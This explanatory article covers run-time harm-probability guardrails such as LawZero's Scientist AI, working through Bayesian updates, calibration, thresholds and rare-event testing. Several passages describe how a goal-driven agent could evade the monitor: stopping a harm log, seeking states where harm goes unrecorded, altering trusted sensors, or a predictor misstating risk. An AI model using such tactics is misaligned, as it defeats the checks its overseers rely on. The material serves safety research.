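# Estimating tiny probabilities of catastrophe with imperfectly calibrated neural models

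## What is a harm-probability guardrail?

A harm-probability guardrail is a safety check that runs while an AI system is in use. Before the system takes an action or gives an answer, a separate model estimates how likely that step is to cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the guardrail blocks the step. A prominent version comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025.

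Nobody can test an AI system on every input it might meet. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging each candidate action at run time and rejecting those that carry too much risk. Judging one action is a far smaller task than vouching for all possible actions in advance.

### One action through the loop

Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes steps towards a goal on its own, looks after a company's servers. A disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes to delete a folder. The guardrail takes the proposed action and its context as input. The context covers the state of the server, the request the agent received and the steps it has taken so far.

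The guardrail passes both to the predictor, a learned model written Q, which estimates the probability of harm if the deletion goes ahead. Harm here is a yes-or-no event that people have defined beforehand, such as the permanent loss of customer records. If the predictor returns 0.005, the guardrail compares this with the rejection threshold C, the highest probability of harm that the operators will accept for one action. The deletion goes ahead if C is 0.01, but if C is 0.001, the guardrail blocks it and the agent has to propose something else or stop.

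The comparison is trivial to program, but it is hard to get a trustworthy harm probability from the predictor and to choose C. The threshold applies to each action separately, while risk accumulates over many actions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of 25 actions in a row, each with a harm probability of 0.1, which together have a probability of about 0.93 of ending in harm.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

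A useful estimate of harm must account for unlikely but dangerous possibilities. One way to do this is with Bayesian probability, which starts with theories. A theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations and harm. In the server example, we consider just two theories. Under theory A, the folder holds only temporary files, and the probability that deleting it causes harm is one in ten million. Under theory B, the folder also holds customer records that may exist nowhere else, and the probability of harm is 0.5.

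The prior is the weight each theory has before any evidence, say 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. The overall probability of harm is the average of the theories' probabilities, weighted accordingly. Theory B contributes 0.01 × 0.5 and theory A contributes almost nothing, so the total is about 0.005, as in the example.

Now the agent lists the contents of the folder and finds a large file that someone opened yesterday. Such a file would turn up with a probability of 0.1 under theory A and 0.4 under theory B. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the evidence under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

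- theory A: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099
- theory B: 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004
- new weight of B: 0.004 ÷ (0.099 + 0.004) ≈ 0.039

These new weights are the posterior. The probability of harm is now about 0.039 × 0.5, or 0.019, so a guardrail with C set to 0.01 blocks a deletion that it would have allowed before the update. Almost all of that probability comes from theory B, which is probably false, since theory A is still about 25 times as likely.

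Instead of averaging in this way, a guardrail can use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible, which is how the 2024 paper derives upper bounds on the risk. With either method, the theories can also define "harm" differently, so an ambiguous safety instruction adds to the estimated risk when one plausible reading of it makes the action dangerous.

Many of the ways a guardrail can fail come from differences between three probabilities. The true harm probability, P\*, is the probability under the process that actually generates events, which is one in ten million if theory A is right and 0.5 if theory B is. The posterior probability, written P_n for a dataset of n observations, is 0.019 in both cases, because it depends only on the prior and the evidence. The predictor's output, Q, is meant to approximate P_n, and could be 0.019, 0.012 or much less accurate.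 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that P_n can itself be wrong because of too little data or a bad prior, and that limited computing power makes Q differ from P_n.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor assigns a harm probability of 0.02 to each of 1,000 actions, and about 20 of them turn out to be harmful, it is well calibrated at that level. It might still be badly calibrated at 0.0001, and 1,000 actions would be too few to test this well because most likely none of them would be harmful.

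### Odds and log-odds

Very small probabilities are awkward to compare on the ordinary scale, where one in ten thousand and one in a million are both close to zero. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
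| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 1 to 999,999 | −13.8 |

On this scale every tenfold drop in a small probability is a step of about 2.3.

The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses a predictor's estimates of the probability of harm if the system releases its answer and if it abstains. It withholds the answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold λ (α in the paper). A λ of 0.69 corresponds to a doubling of the odds. With that threshold, if the probability of harm is one in a million when the system abstains and fifty in a million when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 3.9 and the guardrail withholds the answer. A fixed threshold C of one in ten thousand would allow the same answer. The log-odds rule therefore gives more weight to very small probabilities, because it depends on the ratio between two of them.

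Bengio and colleagues clip probabilities at a small floor ε before taking logarithms, to avoid infinite values. They do not specify ε, but the rule ignores any rise that stays below it. With ε at one in a million, for example, a jump from one in a billion to one in a hundred million counts as no change. The rule also assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. This is usually true for a chatbot, but for a car approaching a child on the road, doing nothing may be the worst option available. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis or a safe default action.

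### Scientist AI

Bengio wants the guardrail to use a predictor called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe it as a system that explains the world from observations and does not act in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, a neural network that uses those theories to give probabilities for answers to questions.

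The proposal puts great weight on the predictor being non-agentic, meaning that it pursues no goals, because a model with a stake in the outcome could misstate a risk to get an action approved. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into the range of actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. The design restricts the system's actions and preferences without limiting its intelligence.

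Two features of the training are meant to keep preferences out of the predictor. First, most text records what people said, which may be false or self-serving, so LawZero's pipeline would rewrite "the Earth is flat" as a statement that a certain source claimed this on a certain date. The predictor then has to work out whether the claim is true. Second, under a rule called consequence invariance, the training process scores a prediction only on how well it fits a fixed body of data and the prior, and never on what happens after someone uses it.

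A predictor of this kind could guard other companies' AI agents by assessing, for example, whether running a piece of code would create a security risk. It could also guard copies of itself. A user might ask even a system without goals how to design a biological weapon, and the guardrail would then judge the act of answering. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, or that system may find a way around it.

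### Why the posterior needs a shortcut

The posterior over two theories can be worked out by hand. The 2024 paper tests its guardrails on a problem not much larger, a gambling machine with ten levers. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the levers' average payouts, and the machine explodes if any payout exceeds a certain limit. There are only 1,024 possible strings, so a computer can update the posterior probability of each one after every pull.

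A general predictor must consider many more theories. Scientist AI puts no limit on the length of a theory, but its prior gives exponentially less weight to theories with longer descriptions. In the usual form, each extra bit halves the weight. There are about 10^30 descriptions of exactly 100 bits, which is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Bayes' rule requires computing the probability of the entire dataset under every theory, then summing the results. No computer can do that, so researchers call the exact posterior intractable.

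The proposed workaround is amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network once, at great expense, to output approximately the answer that the full calculation would give. Each new question then needs only a quick pass through the network. The term comes from accounting, because the cost of training is spread over all the later questions. One family of methods, generative flow networks or GFlowNets, trains a network to propose theories in proportion to their posterior weight without computing the sum over all theories. Researchers have used such methods to recover small causal models from data. Bengio and colleagues concede that the theories in that work were short and specific to one domain, and that nobody has yet shown how the approach scales.

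The 2026 design adds a slower mode. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to the question, for example that the folder holds the only copy of the records. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and to harm given each combination of them, and the system averages over several samples. This should improve the estimate, but only if the Explainer proposes the statements that matter. A hazard that never appears in the samples can affect the estimate only through the network's quick first guess.

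In theory the approximation improves with more computing power, because the exact posterior is the training objective's only optimum. Some error remains with any finite amount of computing power. The 2024 paper lists the effect of this error among its open problems, along with the possibility that the agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### What LawZero has and has not built

In July 2026 LawZero published a safety case for the predictor, which is a structured argument that the predictor is safe under stated conditions. Its central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors line up to enable serious harm. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the safety case "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and describes proposed experiments, not results. The safety case does not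 cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

The rest is a research programme, which is now well funded. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts the support from the Canadian and German governments at CAN$300 million. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and its immediate goal was a guardrail that could attach to existing commercial models. Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) gives 2027 as the date for the first working products.

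There is little published evidence that such a guardrail works. The gambling-machine experiment tested the decision rule, but it used a posterior small enough to calculate directly and thresholds as loose as 0.1, so it provides little evidence about how a neural predictor would perform at a threshold of one in a million. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers, none of which tests a guardrail. This is only weak evidence that no such test exists, because the page also omitted the July safety case.

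### The weight on the smallest numbers

A guardrail against catastrophe is reliable only if its predictor estimates very small probabilities accurately. In the server example, the posterior probability of harm was 0.019 and the threshold C was 0.01. A predictor that gave theory B a weight of 0.01, when the evidence supports 0.039, would put the probability of harm at 0.005, and the guardrail would allow the deletion. With stakes of that size, the company could at least detect the error by counting its lost folders.

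Now suppose the harm is a catastrophe and C is one in a million. The guardrail should release the action only if theory B has a weight below about two in a million. If the evidence supports a weight of one in ten thousand but the predictor's output corresponds to one in a million, the guardrail will release an action fifty times as risky as the threshold allows. On the ordinary probability scale, the predictor's error is about 0.00005, and the operators would have no record of past catastrophes to check it against.

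## Is a model's output probability the same as the probability of harm?

A figure such as one in a million can describe how often a chatbot writes a certain kind of reply, or how likely that reply is to hurt someone. The first is a behaviour rate, which people easily mistake for a probability of harm, partly because the same neural network often produces both figures.

### What each number describes

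The behaviour rate is a property of a model and a set of inputs. The model stays fixed, and the randomness comes from the choice of inputs and from sampling, because a chatbot picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using the probabilities it has computed. Researchers measure the rate by running the model many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. For behaviours too rare to count this way, they need methods such as importance sampling. The rate depends heavily on the inputs, so a rate measured on ordinary questions does not apply to deliberate attacks.

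The predictor's output Q involves no randomness once training is over and the query is fixed. In the 2026 design, the predictor keeps no memory between queries, so its quick mode always returns the same number for the same query. The slower mode's output varies a little because it samples the statements it averages over. Anyone with access to the predictor can read Q directly.

The posterior probability P_n is also a fixed number for a given prior and dataset, even though the full Bayesian calculation needed to find it is infeasible. It expresses uncertainty about which theory is right and about what would happen under each one. Because P_n is fixed, Bengio and colleagues can treat the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.01" as either true or false, even when the harm itself is uncertain.

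The true harm probability P\* describes randomness in the world. Measuring P\* would require repeating the same action in the same circumstances and counting the harmful outcomes, which nobody can do for a catastrophe. For lesser harms, investigators can count outcomes over many similar actions, which gives an average for those actions.

### A dangerous instruction in 10 million replies

Suppose a chatbot writes a working instruction for making a toxin once in 10 million replies, and that one in 1,000 of these instructions leads to someone being hurt. Then, for a randomly chosen reply:

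P(harm) = P(instruction) × P(harm given instruction) = 10^−7 × 10^−3 = 10^−10

The risk of injury from this source is one in 10 billion per reply. A service that sends a billion replies a day would, on average, give about 100 dangerous instructions a day and cause one injury every ten days. These estimates can help an operator decide whether to run the service.

A guardrail, however, evaluates one reply at a time. The probability of harm is one in 1,000 for a reply that contains the instruction, ten million times the average, and practically zero for a pancake recipe. Hardly any reply carries a risk close to the average of one in 10 billion. If a guardrail with a rejection threshold C of one in a million used that average, it would release every reply, including the 100 dangerous ones.

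The average also hides differences between users. Suppose that only one request in 100,000 comes from a person trying to obtain the instruction, and that the chatbot gives it to one in 100 of them. The overall behaviour rate is still one in 10 million, but each of their requests carries a risk of 10^−2 × 10^−3, or one in 100,000, before the chatbot responds. Multiplying by one in 1,000 is also valid only if that factor describes the people who receive the instruction. A developer who estimated it from typical users, few of whom would ever make a toxin, would get a number that is much too low.

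The probability of harm depends on the information the guardrail receives. A guardrail whose input includes ten previous questions about laboratory equipment should assign a different probability from one that receives only the latest message, and both probabilities can be correct given the information available.

For the reply that contains the instruction, the four numbers might look like this:

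| Quantity | Value in the example | What is random | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | 1 in 10 million | Inputs and sampled tokens | Running the chatbot and counting |
| True harm probability, P\* | 1 in 1,000 | What happens after the reply | Outcomes of many comparable replies |
| Posterior, P_n | 1 in 250 | Which theory is right, and events under each theory | The full Bayesian calculation |
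| Predictor's output, Q | 1 in 100,000 | Nothing, in the quick mode | Reading the output |

Here P_n is higher than P\* because the data don't rule out a theory in which the instruction is easier to follow than it really is. Q is far too low because the network's training data contained nothing like this text. The guardrail uses only Q, so with C at one in 10,000 it releases the reply, even though P_n and P\* are both well above the threshold.

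Even a perfect predictor gives different numbers for different questions about the same reply. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability that the statement is true and a 30% probability that releasing this answer will cause harm. The system withholds the answer because of the second estimate.

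### Why a probable sentence can be false

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability a model gives the sentence "this is safe" depends on the wording as well as the meaning, so it is not the probability that something is safe. The model might give this sentence a probability of one in 1,000 and "I can see no hazard in this step" one in a billion, although the two mean much the same. A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this does not remove the effect of an unusual choice of words.

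A more basic difficulty is that people's reasons for writing a sentence go beyond its being true. Suppose an AI agent is about to install a software update, and 80% of such updates are safe. Vendors describe 95% of their safe updates as safe, but they also describe 90% of their unsafe updates as safe. We can calculate two probabilities:

- that the vendor's notes call the update safe: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.94
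- that the update is safe, given that the notes call it safe: 0.76 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.81

Now the agent installs the update on a test machine, which crashes. Suppose this happens with 5% of safe updates and 80% of unsafe ones. The probability that the update is safe drops to about 0.21. But suppose another writer with the same habits describes the update without having heard about the crash. The probability that this text calls the update safe is still about 0.91. A model trained to predict text should output 0.91, and it would be perfectly calibrated for that task. A guardrail that used 0.91 as the probability of safety would greatly overestimate it.

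Token probabilities are more useful when the question allows only a few short answers, such as "yes" or "no", because the probability is not split between many phrasings of the same answer. According to *No Answer Needed* (2025), which studies ways of predicting whether a model will answer correctly, token probabilities often track a model's confidence in simple classification tasks of this kind. They are still probabilities of text, however, and the prompt can change them a great deal.

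### Three kinds of confidence score

Developers can get a probability from a language model by reading its token probabilities, asking it to write down a probability, or training a separate classifier. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating token probabilities and written ones as interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other.

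A model's token probabilities for the same answer can vary widely with the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each model's answer and its stated probability fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt.

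The prompt also changed which answers scored highest. Kim and Kang measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The results for token scores were 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while the result for written probabilities stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the prompt clearly changed which method was better. This may be one reason earlier studies disagree about which method is best.

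Probabilities that models state in writing can also be unreliable. When the researchers supplied the answers, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. Both answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. Changing a correct answer from another accepted spelling to the standard one raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average gap between correct and wrong answers.

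These results matter for guardrails because a guardrail usually judges text that another system wrote. Kim and Kang found that a threshold set on a model's own answers does not carry over to answers from other sources, and they recommend calibrating on the same source and prompt that the guardrail will use. The log-odds rule could be especially sensitive to wording if developers built it on an ordinary language model, because it subtracts the estimate for abstaining from the estimate for answering, and the two come from differently worded queries. The odds at 0.732 are sixteen times the odds at 0.149, while a log-odds threshold λ of 0.69 corresponds to only a twofold difference.

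The experiment does not show that a real guardrail would err this much. It covered short factual questions in English, mostly with small models that did no reasoning before they answered, and it measured correctness, not harm. The instability was also much smaller with multiple-choice questions, where the same method was always better at ranking answers. A guardrail that uses a narrow question in a fixed format should avoid some of this instability.

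Developers can instead train a classifier on examples with known labels. *No Answer Needed* uses a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a language model's activations, to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The researchers fitted the probe to 10,000 stored examples in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. The probe makes its prediction before the model has written anything, whereas methods that compare sampled answers typically need 10 to 20 of them per question. A classifier doesn't rely on how the model words its confidence, but it does depend on its training examples, and an earlier attempt to train models to predict their own success worked less well on new kinds of task.

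A classifier's score also reflects how common harm was in its training set. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, and it gives a new action a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one action in a million is harmful in real use, and each kind of action otherwise looks as it did in training, the correct odds are 99 to 999,999. The probability of harm is then about one in 10,000. The score may still rank actions well by risk, but it is not directly comparable with C. Kim and Kang did not test classifiers, so their study does not show whether a trained score would be more stable than the other two.

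### Separating claims from facts

LawZero's answer is the pipeline from the flat-Earth example, which separates claims from facts in the training data. In the 2026 paper, only direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is a "communication act". In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in this category.

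In the update example, the dataset would record that the vendor called the update safe on a certain date and that the test machine crashed. "The update is safe" is a latent variable, a statement whose truth is not in the dataset and which the predictor has to infer.

Labels alone would not teach the predictor to do this, because most of the data would still be claims. The training procedure therefore also requires the Explainer to include the truth of each claim among the possible explanations for why someone made it. The predictor must give this explanation a probability, which training adjusts based on how well the explanation helps account for the data. Users can then ask about the update itself and, if all goes well, get an answer near 0.21 instead of 0.91.

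Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour such factual explanations because a single fact can explain many observations. One fault in the update can explain crash reports from hundreds of companies, a sudden correction by the vendor and a failed test, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. The argument is reasonable, but they present it as an assumption that experiments should check, for example by asking a model about pairs of statements that differ only in whether they express a fact or a claim.

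The paper acknowledges other gaps in its proposal. It describes what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Few records outside mathematics and science qualify as facts, so the predictor would have to generalise from subjects where it has seen many facts to subjects where it has seen almost none. Some records will end up in the wrong category, and an attacker might target the sorting.

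The meaning of a statement could also drift during training. For example, "The update is safe" might come to mean "experts would call the update safe", which fits most of the data nearly as well. Bengio said in the talk that he could not completely rule this out, and suggested tests that compare the predictor's use of language with that of an ordinary language model.

A model may also contain information that its answers do not reveal, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio concedes that the predictor may have this problem, but he argues that with enough data and computing power its confident answers would still be reliable, and that a guardrail could block any action whose harmfulness remains uncertain. Future harm is neither certain nor impossible, so he would ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies within a given range, a question that has a definite answer.

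Blocking whenever in doubt is a sound rule, but it becomes very restrictive when C is very small. If C is one in a million, the guardrail can release an action only if the predictor assigns high confidence to the probability of harm being below that level, which may never happen for many useful actions.

### When harm goes unrecorded

A predictor learns about harm from data such as logs, sensor readings and reports. Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out an ambiguity in such data. One theory is that the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and another is that it is 1 when harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories predict exactly the same observations. Bayes' rule then multiplies their weights by the same factor each time, so more data of the same kind cannot change the ratio between them from its value in the prior.

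Once the recording fails, the data support the wrong theory. Suppose a log records every loss of customer records on a company's servers, and the two theories, "loss" and "log", each have a weight of 0.5. The agent proposes a command that deletes a folder and also stops the log. The probability of harm is 0.9 under "loss" but 0.001 under "log", because a stopped log shows no losses. The weighted average is about 0.45, so a guardrail with a threshold C of 0.01 blocks the command.

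But suppose that three servers without a guardrail have already run the same command. Each time, customers lost their records but the log showed no problem. A clean log has a probability of 0.1 under "loss" and 0.999 under "log", so three clean logs reduce the weight of "loss" to about 0.001. The estimated probability of harm falls to about 0.002, and the guardrail now allows the command even though it did harm all three times.

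This could happen by accident, but an agent with goals of its own might also cause it. The 2024 paper describes a world in which the harm record is accurate except in a few hard-to-reach states. An agent that wants to get past the guardrail can try to reach one of those states, where it can do harm that isn't recorded. Such states would hardly ever appear in the training data.

The paper's upper bounds offer a partial defence because they use the most pessimistic plausible theory, where a theory is plausible if its weight is above a cut-off α. If α is low enough, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set as long as the recording has not failed, and the guardrail uses the 0.9 from "loss". If "loss" also counts tampering with the record as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This assurance no longer holds after an undetected failure. In the example, "loss" would drop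 out of the set after three false records unless α were about 0.001 or lower.

Separating claims from facts could also help here. If the dataset contains "the log showed no loss", the predictor can still consider the possibility that the log missed a loss, but recording the entry as "no loss occurred" turns any mistake in the log into a fact. The 2026 rules still allow this error because they treat direct measurements as facts, so someone has to decide which instruments to trust. The formal argument assumes that every observation in the dataset is true and doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of the data. An agent that can alter a trusted sensor could therefore add a falsehood that the predictor treats as certain.

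## How small are the probabilities that matter?

An operator can work out the rejection threshold C by comparing what an action is worth with the damage it might do. Suppose that releasing the action brings a benefit B, that harm would cost L, and that the probability of harm is p. The expected loss is then p × L. Blocking avoids this loss but gives up the benefit, so the guardrail should block when

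p × L > B, or equivalently p > B ÷ L

C is therefore B ÷ L. If deleting a folder saves a company $50 and losing the customer records would cost it $500,000, C is one in 10,000.

A catastrophe costs far more, so C is lower. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). For a loss of $1 billion, C is one in a million if the answer is worth $1,000 to its user, and one in a billion if it is worth $1.

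Strictly, p should be the increase in risk that the action causes, because some risk remains even if the guardrail blocks the action. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that such increases should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The log-odds threshold λ limits a relative increase, so an operator cannot derive it from B and L alone.

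People disagree about what to put into the formula, and a hundredfold disagreement about L, for instance over how to value future generations, becomes a hundredfold disagreement about C. Benefits are also hard to measure. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's acceptable ratio of risk to benefit and used company revenue to measure the benefit, but Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty.

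### How small risks add up

The cost rule looks at one action at a time. An operator who wants to avoid even a single catastrophe also needs to limit the total risk. If each of N independent actions has a harm probability p, the chance that none of them causes harm is (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

This gives the earlier figure of 0.93 for 25 steps at 0.1. For a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the probability of at least one harm is about 0.63. The average number of harms in such a run is one, but some runs contain two or more and about 37% contain none.

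To keep the total risk below a small limit R, the operator can reverse the formula and allow each action a probability of harm of about R ÷ N. This is safe even if the actions are not independent, because the probability of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities.

Suppose a service sends a billion replies a day, or 365 billion a year, and its operator accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. If every reply could carry a risk as high as the threshold, C would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion. In practice most replies carry almost no risk. If only one reply in a million comes near the threshold and the rest add nothing, the 1% is spread over 365,000 replies a year, and C can be about 3 in 100 million. The right C depends on how many risky requests arrive, which the operator may not know in advance and which attackers can increase.

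Aviation's best-known safety number, one in a billion per flight hour, came from this kind of division. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, accident statistics put accidents caused by aircraft systems at four in every 10 million flight hours, assuming that systems caused a tenth of all accidents. The new target was less than one in every 10 million. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so the target was divided by 100 to set the limit for each. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the figure to the certification of Concorde, when British officials found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every hazard.

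A limit therefore means little unless we know which risks it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined later replaced them, which hardly changed the overall standard.

### The cost of too much caution

With thresholds this low, it may seem prudent to inflate every estimate of harm. The earlier answer worth $1,000, with a possible loss of $1 billion, has a C of one in a million. If the true risk is one in 10 million, blocking the answer wastes $900, the benefit minus an expected loss of $100. If the true risk is one in 100,000, releasing it causes a net expected loss of $9,000. Both risks are a factor of ten from the threshold, but the second mistake costs ten times as much, because the cost of a wrong release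 grows with the risk while a wrong block can never cost more than the answer's benefit.

This justifies some caution, but harmless actions usually far outnumber dangerous ones. In the example, a guardrail that wrongly blocks more than ten answers for every dangerous one it stops does more harm than good.

Always assuming the worst would block nearly every action, because almost any action ends in disaster under some conceivable theory. In the gambling-machine experiment by Bengio and colleagues, when the plausibility cut-off α was close to 0, the guardrail included so many pessimistic theories that it rejected almost every lever. Explosions were rare, but the agent earned little, and loosening C did not solve the problem. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded.

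Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still classify a harmless action as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, which would give the guardrail evidence against such theories.

### Why counting fails

The obvious way to check a small probability is naive sampling, which means running the process n times and dividing the number of events by n. For a true probability p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

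relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

The product np is the expected number of events, so precision depends on how many events the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 events, which takes about 100 million trials when the probability is one in a million.

Often the tester sees no events at all, but this still gives an upper limit on the event's probability, p. The chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. A million trials without an event therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is below three in a million.

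| Probability | Trials for a 10% relative error | Event-free trials needed to show that the probability is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Even a system that meets the limit will often fail such a test. If the limit is one in a million and the true probability is half that, the system has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3 million trials without an event. For a 90% chance of passing, the true probability would have to be about one in 28 million.

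A Bayesian calculation still needs data. If we start by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after n trials without an event, the probability of an event on the next trial is 1 ÷ (n + 2), or about one in a million after a million trials. A more optimistic prior gives a lower figure, but the extra confidence comes from the prior.

The numbers of trials in the table are large, but some are feasible for measuring a chatbot's behaviour rate. At one second per reply, 100 million replies would take one machine about three years, or about 1,200 machines one day. A rate of one in a billion would take a thousand times as much computing. Measuring the rate of harm itself is a different kind of problem, because each trial would be a real action that could cause a catastrophe.

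### The precedent from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the probability.

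The accumulation formula makes the requirement for each step even stricter. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 of them in ten hours, so the probability of failure per input must be below about 3 in 10^15.

Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extend the trend. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers fixed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

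The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can reveal this correlation when joint failures are common, but it cannot rule out correlation at failure rates too low to observe. Stacking several guardrails has the same problem, since predictors trained on similar data could well miss the same hazard.

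Software is now much easier to test in bulk, and a million copies of a model could accumulate 10 billion hours in just over a year. Butler and Finelli allowed for this kind of exception, noting that a system that receives one input a day but processes it in a tenth of a second could complete the necessary tests in about 16 months. They added that the tester must also know whether each output is correct. For a guardrail's predictor, checking the outputs is harder than running the tests, because nobody knows the correct probability of a catastrophe.

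Later work is somewhat less pessimistic about software in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

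### Numerical limits in other industries and in AI

Several industries nevertheless publish probability limits that are too low to verify by testing. The FAA sets the aviation limit below, and Koessler and colleagues collected the others.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One type of catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
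| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion per year; acceptable below 1 in 100 billion |

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. An AI developer therefore cannot look up a standard value for C.

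Aviation also doesn't rely on the number alone. The FAA generally does not allow a single failure, however improbable, to cause a catastrophe. Engineers estimate the probability of a catastrophic combination of failures from the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure. If failures are independent, two parts that each fail on one flight in 100,000 would both fail on one flight in 10 billion. The FAA expects engineers to check that the failures are independent. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts disciplined checks of its requirements and design. Engineers can't directly apply the calculation from part failure rates to a neural predictor, because it has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

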